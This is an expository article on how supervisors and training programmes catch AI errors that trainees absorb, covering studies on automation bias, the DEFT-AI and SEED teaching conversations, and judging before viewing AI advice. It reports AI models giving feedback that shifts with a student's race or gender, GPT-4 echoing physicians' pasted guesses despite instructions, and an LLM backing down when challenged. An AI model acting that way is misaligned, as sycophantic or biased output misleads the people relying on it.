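AI feedback can differ systematically between groups. Education Week (2026) reports on a study by Mei Tan and Lena Phalen, who asked AI models for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade students. The feedback changed with the race or gender the researchers gave for the student. Someone who read the comments on only one essay couldn't have seen this, because each comment might have seemed reasonable by itself. A supervisor has the same problem, since he never sees what the software would have written about the same session if the trainee had been someone else.

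### How far teachers correct a wrong grade

Programmes that use AI scores usually rely on a qualified person to correct them, the third of the four steps. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024) listed automation bias among the challenges for AI in testing. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) later tested how teachers handle a wrong grade.

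Researchers recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece and showed each of them one student exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four of the student's five answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers had chosen the suggested grade themselves, but they randomly told each teacher that it came from either a colleague or an AI. Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off in either case.

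| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When a grade was too harsh, teachers corrected about 54% of the error if they thought a colleague had given the grade and about 47% if they thought an AI had. The difference was 0.20 points, or 0.30 after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, and the paper's headline figure of 22% comes from the adjusted difference. When a grade was too lenient, its supposed source made no reliable difference to the correction.

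This effect is modest, but the grading task was very easy because teachers had a checklist of which answers were right and only had to add up the marks. Real essays and therapy sessions don't come with such a list. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity and time pressure might increase reliance on AI or might prompt teachers to think more for themselves. Objecting also takes more work in practice, and Beck and colleagues found that online workers objected less when they had to supply the correction.

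Goulas and colleagues concentrate on harsh grades, but the table suggests that lenient ones may also be a problem. Under both labels, teachers corrected less of the undue credit than of the undue criticism. They may have been generous and given some marks for effort. The experiment can't settle this because every teacher saw a suggested grade, so nobody knows what they would have given without one. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, the registration of an experiment scheduled for autumn 2025, includes a group of teachers who see no AI grade, so that experiment can measure how far the suggestion moves teachers' marks.

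It is also unclear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign that the AI was competent. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI even when the grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying what they had done.

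The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and little effect among the others. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that the most technologically confident supervisor will be the best at checking an AI's assessments. The label influenced teachers even though they were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all.

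### The case for AI feedback

The best argument for these tools is that the alternative is often no feedback. If a trainee therapist sees 12 clients a week and her supervisor reviews one recording, the other 11 sessions go unheard, but software can cover all 12. In many clinics the trainee also chooses which recording to bring, and she may avoid the session that went badly or not realise which one did.

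Human assessment has faults too. The Society points out that supervisors often rate trainees from memory at the end of a term. Recent sessions then count for too much, one strong quality can raise the ratings for everything else, and supervisors tend to be lenient. A record of every session could correct some of these biases. Comparing AI with an ideal supervisor who has watched every session would be unfair, because very few trainees have one.

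There is also evidence that AI feedback can help. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* describes a study by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which an OpenAI model graded mathematical proofs about as accurately as humans did. Students who used the model wrote proofs that scored 11% better than those of students without access to it.

The University of Michigan's *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential* describes a randomised trial with 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants. An AI system, FeedbackWriter, judged essays against a rubric and drafted comments, which the assistants could accept, edit or reject. Students who received this feedback made significantly better revisions, and the gains were larger when assistants adopted more of the suggestions. This is good evidence that AI can help a grader write useful comments.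 The trial doesn't show how often assistants accepted incorrect suggestions, or whether the students would write a better essay next time without help.

The evidence is thinner in psychotherapy. Brinck, Soldner and colleagues describe it as emerging, dependent on context and at times mixed in *An AI Perspective on Counseling Supervision* (2026). They see benefits in tracking trends across sessions, but warn that supervisors may undervalue intuition and that trainees may become anxious about being constantly judged.

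Whether imperfect feedback is better than none depends largely on the kind of error. A trainee who hears nothing about a session may remain unsure how it went. If the software wrongly tells her that she used a technique well, she loses that doubt and may stop asking about the technique in supervision. The case for AI is therefore stronger when it directs a supervisor to a passage worth hearing than when it tells the trainee that she did well. If the software picks an unimportant passage, the supervisor loses a few minutes, though he may still miss a serious problem in a passage it didn't pick.

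### What professional bodies ask of the supervisor

Mental health guidance consistently holds professionals responsible for decisions made with AI. The Society, a division of the American Psychological Association (APA), says that supervisors remain accountable for clinical decisions and for interpreting any data about a trainee. It also says that AI-generated competency ratings should never be the only basis for a major decision such as advancement or remediation (extra training for someone who is falling behind). This advice comes from a work group and is not APA policy. It draws on the APA's 2025 ethical guidance, which, according to the Society, says that AI should support human decisions without reducing psychologists' accountability for them.

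The Society also says that, before using a tool, supervisors should obtain meaningful consent from patients and make sure that any vendor handling patient information has signed the agreement required by American health privacy law. Scores that a university clinic keeps on its trainees may count as protected educational records. The Society wants supervisors to disclose their own use of AI to trainees and to put the rules for trainees in the supervision agreement. One of those rules is that trainees who are unsure what to do with a client shouldn't consult AI instead of their supervisor.

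Licensing authorities have begun to address the same issues. *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025), a guidance letter prepared for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division, applies to supervisors as well as therapists. It calls for critical review of AI-generated assessments of students so that supervisors don't rely on them too much. It also warns that AI can give a wrong answer when its input lacks information needed for the correct one, as it would if the software had only a transcript of the session with the grieving client.

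Accountability gives a supervisor a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't make them easier to find. A supervisor who reads the AI's draft and the quotations it selected is much like an attending hearing a case presentation, since neither chose the evidence. To check a claim that the trainee handled the session well, he has to listen to parts that the draft doesn't mention. The Society acknowledges that awareness of AI's faults is not enough, and cites the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which wrong advice misled physicians despite their training. It recommends that psychologists reason independently before they consult an AI. For a supervisor, this would mean listening to at least part of the session and writing down his own assessment before he reads the AI's.

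## What can a supervisor do in the teaching conversation?

When a trainee presents a case, her supervisor can catch an AI error at the third of the four steps and prevent the fourth, in which she repeats it alone. To catch the error, he has to find out how she reached her answer. He also has to change what she believes to keep her from repeating it, and a silent correction can't do that. Educators have proposed two methods for this conversation, DEFT-AI and SEED, which consist mainly of questions that a supervisor can ask on an ordinary ward round.

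### DEFT-AI, step by step

When an AI tool gives a judgement that a trainee can't trace and would have to take on trust, a supervisor can use a teaching conversation called DEFT-AI. The name stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation for AI use. According to *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of an article by Abdulnour and colleagues, the first four parts come from an older teaching method. Abdulnour and colleagues want trainees to learn adaptive practice, the ability to switch from efficient routine to slower problem-solving when a case is unfamiliar.

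In the diagnosis step, the supervisor asks how the trainee combined the findings to reach her list of possible diseases. He also asks which AI tool she used, what she typed, whether she tested the answer with further questions, and whether the tool added to her own thinking or replaced it. A handout for teachers from AAAAI (2026), the American society of allergy specialists, recommends having the trainee think out loud first.

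Next, the trainee gives the evidence for and against her diagnosis. The supervisor checks what she knows about the disease and the relevant guidelines, and asks what reason she has to trust the tool on this kind of question. Hill, in *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, would also ask whether she read the sources the AI cited, which is sensible because some LLMs often invent references. The supervisor may also ask her to present a case without AI, which is the part of DEFT-AI closest to measuring unaided performance.

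Feedback starts with the trainee's account of what she missed, both in the case and in her use of the AI. The supervisor then adds his view. In the teaching step, he covers whatever medical knowledge or AI skill she turned out to lack.

The supervisor finishes by recommending how the resident should use AI in future. Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, a set of slides for training clinical teachers, suggest deciding whether she should keep using AI for such cases, what she should do differently, and whether she needs direct supervision when using it. This is a small entrustment decision, and it has the advantage of considering her work with an LLM separately from her work without one.

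### Centaurs and cyborgs

Abdulnour and colleagues base the recommendation on two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" gives some tasks to the AI and keeps the critical decisions. A "cyborg" works with the AI throughout a task and repeatedly refines its output. They advise trainees to work as centaurs on high-risk or uncertain tasks and as cyborgs on well-defined, low-risk ones. The resident whose patient has swollen legs could, for instance, work out the cause herself and ask the LLM only for a list of drugs that make legs swell. Later she could work as a cyborg to write a leaflet on leg care, revising it with the LLM line by line.

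A trainee may not recognise when a task is uncertain. The resident thought she was seeing a routine infection, so a general rule about risk wouldn't have changed what she did. A supervisor can give her a more specific rule, such as writing down her own diagnosis of any new rash or swelling before she opens the LLM. Cyborg use also carries some risk of never-skilling, because beginners often need to practise simple, well-defined tasks.

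According to the medical education company OnlineMedEd, research from 2026 in several industries added a third type, the "self-automator", who hands over a whole task with little oversight. This is roughly what the resident did. The research also found that centaurs got the most accurate results, but if people chose their own way of working, the centaurs may have been more careful to begin with.

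### SEED, for open disagreements

In *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, Heslin (2026) designed SEED (surface, explore, evaluate, decide) for cases where the trainee and the AI disagree. In one of Heslin's invented examples, a medical student sees a 52-year-old woman with sharp chest pain that varies with her position and gets worse when the student presses on the spot. Her heart tracing is normal, and the student would send her home with a cardiology appointment. The hospital's software rates her risk as intermediate and recommends admission for repeated blood tests.

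Heslin doesn't say whether the student or the software is right. The software may lack information that the student has, or the two may differ only in their thresholds for acceptable risk. The supervisor's job is to have the student work through the conflict instead of settling it for her.

The supervisor first brings out the conflict by asking the student to explain her reasoning and say where the AI's recommendation differs. They then explore which findings she weighed most heavily, what information the software used and what it may have missed. When they evaluate the options, she says how confident she is, what would change her mind and what could happen if they followed either recommendation. Finally, they decide what to do. The clinician is still responsible for the decision, so the student practises recording her reasons for overriding the AI, explaining the plan to the patient and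 arranging follow-up.

### When the trainee agrees with the AI

A trainee who has adopted the AI's answer has no disagreement with it to discuss. If the attending had asked the resident in the swollen-legs case where the LLM's view differed from hers, she would have truthfully said that it didn't. SEED, as Heslin describes it, therefore suits trainees who have resisted the AI's answer but has no obvious starting point for those who have accepted it.

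The supervisor can ask what the trainee thought before consulting the AI. If the trainee had a different idea, the supervisor can start SEED from there. But she may not have had one, or she may remember her first impression as closer to the AI's answer than it was. A note she made beforehand would be more reliable.

The supervisor can also supply the disagreement himself by examining the patient before he hears the trainee's conclusion. His examination is then an independent check, and they can start SEED from any difference between their conclusions. This takes time, and it works only if he gets the diagnosis right or at least has doubts.

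*Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes a third approach, in which trainees use the patient's history and mental state to justify including or excluding each item on an AI's list of possible diagnoses. This doesn't depend on disagreement, because a trainee who accepts the whole list still has to find evidence for each item. The supervisor should probably also ask for a diagnosis that isn't on the list, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment seemed to stop looking beyond the options GPT-4 gave them.

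### One conversation, worked through both methods

Suppose the attending questions the resident whose patient has swollen legs before accepting her presentation. He follows DEFT-AI and asks how she arrived at cellulitis. She says that both legs are red, warm and swollen and that the skin between the toes is broken. He asks whether she looked anything up, in the tone he would use to ask about a textbook, and she shows him her exchange with the LLM. The description of the patient she gave it doesn't mention how long the legs have been red.

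The attending notices this gap only because he knows the timing matters. A supervisor focused mainly on her AI skills might have told her to write longer prompts, which wouldn't have helped much because she didn't know what to add.

Next he asks what evidence counts against cellulitis. She mentions that the man has no fever, but some people with cellulitis don't have one, so this doesn't settle it. Then he asks, "When did the redness start, and in which leg?" She answers that it came on over several weeks in both legs. This question exposes the error. The broader question was useful too, because her thin answer showed him that she didn't know which findings separate cellulitis from other causes of red legs.

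With SEED, the attending first has to create a disagreement, so he says that he suspects a fluid problem. The conversation could then go as follows:

| Stage | What the attending asks | What the answer brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | You and the LLM favour infection and I favour fluid. Which findings are we reading differently? | She relied on redness and warmth, which both conditions can cause. |
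| Explore | What information did the LLM have, and what was missing? | It had the broken skin but not the slow onset. |
| Evaluate | What happens to this man if you are wrong, and what happens if I am? | He gets useless antibiotics while the fluid stays, or an infection spreads untreated. |
| Decide | What do we do today, and what would change our minds? | They treat the fluid, hold the antibiotics and examine him again tomorrow, or sooner if he develops a fever or one leg gets worse. |

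Here the error emerges in the explore stage. SEED also makes the resident plan for the possibility that the attending is wrong, which DEFT-AI does less directly. But with SEED the attending had to reveal his diagnosis at the start, so the resident may now defer to him as readily as she deferred to the LLM, and learn just as little. He could reduce this risk by asking her to name the best alternative to infection before he gives his diagnosis.

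### Correcting the rule behind the answer

If the attending stops after naming stasis dermatitis, the resident has the right diagnosis for this patient but may still believe the rule that led to the wrong one, that red, warm, swollen legs mean cellulitis.

Research on misconceptions suggests that he needs to address the rule openly. *Debunking myths in medical education* argues that supplying correct knowledge isn't enough, and that learners must examine their own wrong idea and contrast it with the right one. Much of the research behind this advice involved adolescents learning science. According to *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, a good refutation text, which is written to correct a misconception, states that the old idea is false and the new one is true, and gives enough evidence for the new one, such as a causal explanation.

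The attending can do the same aloud. He tells the resident that redness and warmth don't by themselves mean infection, and that redness developing slowly in both legs is more often due to fluid. He explains that bacteria usually get in through a break in the skin and spread from there, so cellulitis tends to start in one leg and develop over days, while pooled fluid affects both legs and inflames them gradually.

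He should also acknowledge what she got right, since broken skin between the toes can let bacteria in. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* reports that Grospietsch and Mayer took this approach with trainee biology teachers. Their texts acknowledged the "kernel of truth" in popular myths about the brain before correcting the exaggeration. A comparison group took the same neuroscience course without these texts, and their belief in the myths did not decline. Those trainees had apparently learned the science without noticing that it contradicted what they believed.

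The attending can check whether the resident has understood by changing the case. He might describe a man whose left leg became red and painful overnight, and then a woman whose legs have both been red for a month but whose right leg turned hot and tender yesterday. The woman may have cellulitis on top of stasis dermatitis, so her case helps keep the resident from learning a new false rule, that redness in both legs can never involve infection.

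Even a careful explanation may not last. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, medical students understood more after reading refutation texts, but not significantly more than students who read standard texts. Both kinds of text gave the right answer and explained it, which may be what helped. Misconceptions were also harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. The study found no support for the expected hypercorrection effect, in which students gain most where they had been confidently wrong. Mis-skilling may therefore be hard to correct, because a trainee who has learned an AI's error has a misconception, and the AI's explanation may have made her confident in it.

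The results for trainee teachers in *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* are more discouraging. Refutation texts reduced their belief in misconceptions, but the effect soon disappeared. The texts also did not change whether the trainees intended to use teaching practices based on those misconceptions.

None of these studies tested a supervisor's spoken correction or an error learned from AI. A resident may remember a conversation about her own patient better than something she read, and an idea she picked up from an LLM last week may be easier to correct than a belief she has held for years. Still, one good explanation may not be enough, so the attending should ask her about a similar patient some weeks later, without the LLM, and see which rule she uses.

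### Teachers who corrected AI cases in class

There is some evidence from a real course that teachers catch AI errors their students miss. Banerjee, Haddad and colleagues studied 81 first-year medical students in Dubai (*Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, 2026). In groups of four, the students used ChatGPT, Perplexity and other LLMs to write patient cases about metabolism, then presented them in tutorials. After final grades were out, 60 students completed a questionnaire. The researchers also held three focus groups of ten students, one for each grade band, moderated by students from outside the class.

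All three groups described errors in the AI's cases, and students said teachers had spotted mistakes that the students had missed. Teachers often corrected these during or after the presentation. Some students wanted a teacher to check their case beforehand, and one called it "very stressful" to have a professor find an inaccuracy. Supervisors who correct trainees in public may therefore catch more errors at first, but trainees may later tell them less about their AI use.

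Banerjee and colleagues write that students acknowledged they might have absorbed wrong information if teachers hadn't checked the cases. No student quite says this in the comments they cite. The lowest-scoring group came closest, recalling that they kept getting a wrong quiz answer from Google's Gemini and "tried to convince ourselves the wrong answer was correct". Mis-skilling might start this way, but this is only one recollection. The questionnaire covered matters such as engagement, confidence and stress, but not errors, and nobody counted the mistakes or tested whether students still believed any of them later.

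The class got better grades than an earlier one, with a pass rate of 100% against 94%, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the corrections. The earlier class took the course in 2019, at least three years before the AI tools were available, and the researchers ran no statistical test on the difference. They attribute the improvement to the whole course design, which included group work and student presentations as well as AI and teacher review.

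The study also reveals a weakness in Heslin's suggestion that supervisors and trainees ask the AI why its answer differs from theirs. A student in the highest-scoring group recalled asking ChatGPT "Are you sure?" and getting an apology. Backing down when challenged doesn't show that an LLM's first answer was wrong, so the trainee still needs to check another source.

### Do the frameworks work?

No published trial seems to have tested whether DEFT-AI or SEED helps trainees detect AI errors or improves their later unaided performance. Heslin calls for research on whether SEED is practical and what trainees learn from it. Educators have already begun to adopt DEFT-AI. AAAAI recommends it to teachers, and *From authoring to editing* uses its risk categories to propose a set of skills for trainees who review AI-drafted notes.

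Evidence from related experiments is mixed. AJMC's *How the Human Touch Boosts AI Surgical Training* reports a randomised trial in which medical students learned and transferred surgical skills better when a human instructor used AI data to teach them than when they received AI feedback alone. This supports keeping a teacher involved, but the instructor's task was to improve the students' technique, not to find the AI's mistakes. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so a few conversations on the subject probably won't protect a resident either. The evidence step in DEFT-AI looks more promising, and worth testing, because the trainee has to check a particular answer. A fair test would randomly assign supervisors to DEFT-AI or their usual teaching, then examine their trainees weeks later without AI.

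The conversation also takes time. Suppose again that one in 50 of a resident's cases contains an AI error she has accepted, and that a full DEFT-AI conversation takes five minutes. An attending who held one for every case would spend more than four hours in conversation for each error he had a chance to find. Asking only what counts against the diagnosis might take half a minute per case, or 25 minutes per error, though he would miss more errors. Heslin says that short exchanges can be enough, and Hill compares DEFT-AI to the One-Minute Preceptor, a well-known method for brief bedside teaching. The conversations would also teach the resident something in the 49 cases without such an error.

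A busy attending can't hold the full conversation about every case, and he can't rely on picking the cases that sound wrong, because an LLM's errors often sound right. He could hold it when a mistake would be dangerous or when the resident is seeing a condition for the first time. Adding one ordinary case a day at random would give him some chance of finding errors he had no reason to suspect.

Many supervisors also know less about AI than their trainees do. Chang and Day describe a supervisor who sees a resident consulting his phone before a presentation and worries that the AI "knows" more than she does. They and UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* recommend shared learning, in which the supervisor admits what she doesn't know and learns about the tool alongside the trainee. This is reasonable for prompts and software features. In the swollen-legs conversation, the attending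 needed no technical knowledge to ask when the redness had started, but he needed to know about stasis dermatitis. If neither he nor the resident had known about it, learning about the LLM together would not have taught them about it, and they would have had to consult a textbook or a dermatologist.

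## What can a training programme change?

A training programme can change the routine for every case, including when trainees see an AI's answer and how supervisors check their work. It can also change what examinations test. Educators have proposed several such measures, but most are supported by argument rather than testing. The best-tested measure is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

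### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A trainee who has written down her own answer can compare it with the AI's, so she may be less likely to accept the AI's answer when it is wrong. Writing down an answer acts on the second of the four steps.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for each. Some trainees recorded an answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, while others saw it first. Half of the recommendations contained a deliberate error. For example, one scenario described a student who rarely volunteered answers but took notes, finished tasks and participated in other ways. The AI's advice wrongly treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement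 and emphasised calling on students at random.

| | Own judgment first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and reason both right when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Plan and reason both right when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied both the AI's wrong plan and its wrong reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |

A third group worked without AI. When the AI was wrong, trainees who had judged first did about as well as this group, while those who had seen the advice first did worse.

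Judging first made little difference to accuracy when the AI was right, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss of around ten percentage points. If judging first lowers accuracy by one point when the AI is right and raises it by 16 when the AI is wrong, as in the table, it improves average accuracy whenever the AI errs in more than about 6% of cases. If the true loss is ten points, the AI would have to err in more than about 38% of cases. A programme might still accept some loss of accuracy, because trainees who answer first get practice they would otherwise miss.

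Nobody knows whether that practice lasts. About two weeks later, Yan gave the trainees six new scenarios without AI. Those who had judged first got 47.2% right, against 40.8% for those who had seen the AI first and 45.2% for those who had never used it. These differences could be due to chance.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect on acceptance when members of the public judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy more if they saw it before giving their own verdict. But judging first gives only partial protection. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases alone and then again with AI advice. Their accuracy still fell by about 7 points when the advice was wrong, and rose by only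 3 when it was right.

People who have committed to an answer may also be slow to give it up when they should. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, whether the AI was right or wrong. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes earlier research in which experts who judged first used AI advice less, even though it was more accurate than they were. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their own answer. When it did, they kept 84% of their right answers but also 41% of their wrong ones.

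*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured how much accuracy physicians lose by judging a case before seeing the AI's advice. Seventy American physicians, 39 of them residents, diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4, which they consulted either at the start or after answering alone. Those who saw the AI first scored 85% overall and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. GPT-4 scored nearly 90% by itself, so this trial mainly shows what people lose by judging first when the advice is good.

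### Keeping the trainee's answer out of the prompt

Everett and colleagues also found that it matters where the trainee records her judgment. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering those answers, but it often seemed to follow them. In a sample of these cases, GPT-4's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When GPT-4 was given only the case, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician who had worked on the same case just 3% of the time.

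A resident who tells a language model that she suspects cellulitis may get her own guess back and treat it as confirmation. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests starting with a neutral prompt and recording the clinician's and the model's judgments separately before giving the model a possible diagnosis. This is untested, but it takes almost no effort, since the resident can write her diagnosis on paper or in a separate form.

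Physicians in the trial spent an average of 57 seconds longer on each case when they judged first, or 92 seconds once the researchers excluded those who hadn't followed the instructions. Only the 92-second increase was statistically significant. At that rate, a resident with 20 patients would need about half an hour more each day.

The measure also can't prevent a mistake that the trainee would have made without the AI. The resident with the swollen-legs patient thought the legs looked infected, so she might well have written "cellulitis" before she opened the LLM. But her attending could still have seen from the record that the idea was hers, and that she needed more teaching on diagnosing red legs than on prompting an LLM.

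### Independent checks on a sample of cases

A supervisor can examine some patients, though not all, before hearing from the trainee. An attending might see one patient a day before the resident presents the case, and a psychotherapy supervisor might rate part of a recording before reading the trainee's account or the software's scores. This addresses the third step, where the error gets past the supervisor. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* similarly recommends that pathologists read a slide alone before any AI marks appear. The software would also record each time a pathologist overrode it, so that the department could look for patterns.

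The experiments on judging first make it plausible that supervisors would catch more errors by doing so, but none of them involved a supervisor checking a trainee. The main drawback is the time required, which depends on how the programme chooses the cases to check. Suppose a resident has accepted an AI error in one of every 50 cases. A supervisor picking cases at random would have to check 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. At ten minutes per case, this would take about 25 hours.

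Checks on a known weakness are much more efficient. If the resident's tool misdiagnoses four out of five patients with redness in both legs, and she accepts every error, two checks on such patients have a 96% chance of finding at least one error. A programme could use most of its checks on cases where the tool tends to fail, and a few on ordinary cases because nobody knows all of a tool's weaknesses. Both calculations assume that the supervisor gets the diagnosis right.

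Offering a second opinion on everything could also lead trainees to reject correct advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three randomised experiments on people who made decisions with AI advice. When they always saw a second opinion too, they followed less of the AI's wrong advice but also ignored more of its right advice. When they could choose when to ask a peer, they avoided ignoring more of the right advice in some cases. It therefore makes sense to let trainees request a check. But a trainee who is confident in a wrong answer won't ask, so the supervisor still needs to choose some cases to check.

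### Disclosure and interaction logs

Supervisors also need to know when AI contributed to a trainee's work. The best evidence that this might help them at the third step comes from *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after seeing the marks of a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. They corrected an error by the first reader in 19.1% of readings when they knew which it was, and in 13.6% when they didn't.

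These figures combine both kinds of first reader, so they don't show that knowing about the AI in particular made the difference. Still, the radiologists' odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, so disclosure could lead a supervisor to reject a trainee's good work because software helped with it.

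Disclosure is also harder for a trainee, whose presentation may mix her own ideas with an LLM's. *How to Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Medical Education* notes that curricula don't give students clear guidance on when and how to report AI use. A usable rule would have to be specific, for example by requiring trainees to disclose whenever AI output influenced a diagnosis, a treatment plan or the wording of a note.

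Interaction logs record what a trainee typed and what the AI answered, so a supervisor would learn more from them, including what the trainee left out. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* (2026) includes logs in an oversight model with four levels. In direct supervision, trainees discuss AI output in their ordinary teaching sessions. In structured review, supervisors look through trainees' logs from time to time. In a periodic audit, the programme examines AI use across whole groups of trainees. The fourth level, an emergency override, sets out what to do when an AI recommends something harmful.

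Nobody seems to have tested the model. The audit is arguably its most useful level, because it could reveal a systematic error that no single supervisor sees often enough to recognise, such as ten residents getting the same wrong answer from the same tool about the same kind of patient.

Trainees may experience log review as surveillance. The psychiatric proposal would require them to justify AI output in teaching sessions and case discussions, which it says doesn't require surveillance of private study. But if supervisors can read every log, they'll see some private study too. A resident who is embarrassed not to know a drug's side effects may use her own phone instead of the hospital's tool. The programme would have no log of the question, and she would probably be less willing to mention it in supervision.

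Letting trainees choose which exchanges to show would reduce this risk, but the supervisor would again see only the evidence the trainee selected. A reasonable compromise is to use a tool the hospital provides, review a random sample of the exchanges about patients, tell trainees in advance and keep the results out of their grades. Exchanges from private study would not be reviewed. The hospital would also have to protect the logs because they contain patient information.

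### Practice with seeded errors

Trainees can practise recognising wrong AI outputs before they have to do so at work. According to BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors’ critical thinking*, a 2025 editorial in BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine proposes training cases in which some AI outputs are correct and others intentionally flawed. Trainees would accept, amend or reject each output and justify the decision from primary sources.

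The proposal is an opinion piece. The study by Waldock and colleagues measured how well students spot errors but not whether they get better with practice. A convincing test would randomly assign trainees to seeded-error practice or ordinary teaching, then measure weeks later how many errors they caught without being told to look. No published trial seems to have done this.

*Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine* describes a related exercise for new students at a medical school. In their first month, before any teaching on genetic diseases, students critiqued ten sets of ChatGPT output, compared their critiques in small groups and got individual feedback on the references they cited. Everyone worked on the same ten sets so that teachers could prepare for the likely mistakes. If students had written their own prompts, the teachers would have faced more than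 150 different outputs.

When scoring students, a programme has to count the right answers they reject as well as the wrong answers they catch, because a student who rejects every answer catches every error. The students in Waldock and colleagues' study caught about 71% of wrong answers but also rejected about 43% of right ones. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a score of 28 points. Rejecting everything would score zero, and perfect judgment would score 100.

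Good materials take a lot of work to make. To produce 24 usable scenarios, Yan had seven experts rate 40 candidates, interviewed eight students about them and ran a pilot with 48 people. Teachers also have to go through every seeded error after the exercise, because a student who misses one and is never told may learn it as correct. A wrong output can be as persuasive in a classroom as on a ward, so a badly run exercise could cause the mis-skilling it's meant to prevent.

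### Asking people how far to trust the AI

A simpler approach is to prompt people to consider whether the AI is right. The aim is trust calibration, or matching one's trust in a tool to its reliability. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu tested this in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), a quasi-experiment with 20 physicians in Japan. The physicians read 20 case histories, each with the software's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the physicians also had to say whether the right diagnosis was on the list.

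The question didn't help. Physicians who answered it diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers had planned the study to detect only a large improvement, of about 15 points.

The physicians' answers suggest why it failed. Half of the lists included the right diagnosis, and the physicians said so for 87% of these. They also said the right diagnosis was there for 64% of the lists that lacked it. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that the physicians had nothing to help them recognise when they were trusting the software too much.

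Physicians who judged a list correctly also made the right diagnosis more often (54.5% against 20.8%). That doesn't mean better calibration would produce better diagnoses, since someone who knows the diagnosis can easily tell whether it is on the list.

Later work also gives little support to general reminders. In 2026, Kıyak and colleagues tested a warning on medical students, and it failed. Yan's trial the same year changed what trainees did before they saw the advice, and this had a clear effect.

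### A curriculum for editing AI notes

*From authoring to editing* (2026) combines several of these measures in a framework for trainees who use ambient AI scribes. It divides the review of a drafted note into four skills and proposes an exercise for each, mostly in simulated visits.

| Skill | Exercise | What teachers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Correct a draft that contains seeded errors, which become harder over time | Share of errors found and properly corrected |
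| Clinical reconciliation | Fix a draft that has the facts right but the priorities or the order of reasoning wrong | Quality of the edits and of the reasons for them |
| Independent generation | Write a full note without AI at regular intervals | Quality of the note over time |
| Trust calibration | Decide whether to use, edit or override drafts from visits that scribes handle well and badly | Quality of those decisions, and confidence compared with errors actually caught |

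Clinical reconciliation addresses a problem that ordinary fact-checking would miss. A draft note for the patient with swollen legs could record the warmth, the broken skin and the slow onset correctly, but still point towards infection because it put the onset at the end among minor details.

The calibration exercise lets trainees compare what they think they caught with what they actually caught, a comparison that the physicians in Sakamoto and colleagues' study lacked. A trainee who thinks she caught nearly every error and then learns that she found four out of nine has a specific reason to slow down.

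The framework is presented as a proposal, with its skills, their order and its tests all still to be validated. Few schools seem ready to try it. In May 2026, a review by the same group covered public information from the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding. Two had made AI part of the core curriculum and two were running pilots, but none of the curricula it found explicitly covered ambient scribes.

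### Returning every correction

A programme can reduce silent corrections by sending each change the supervisor makes back to the trainee who did the work. This feedback comes between the third and fourth steps, after the supervisor has caught an error and before the trainee repeats it.

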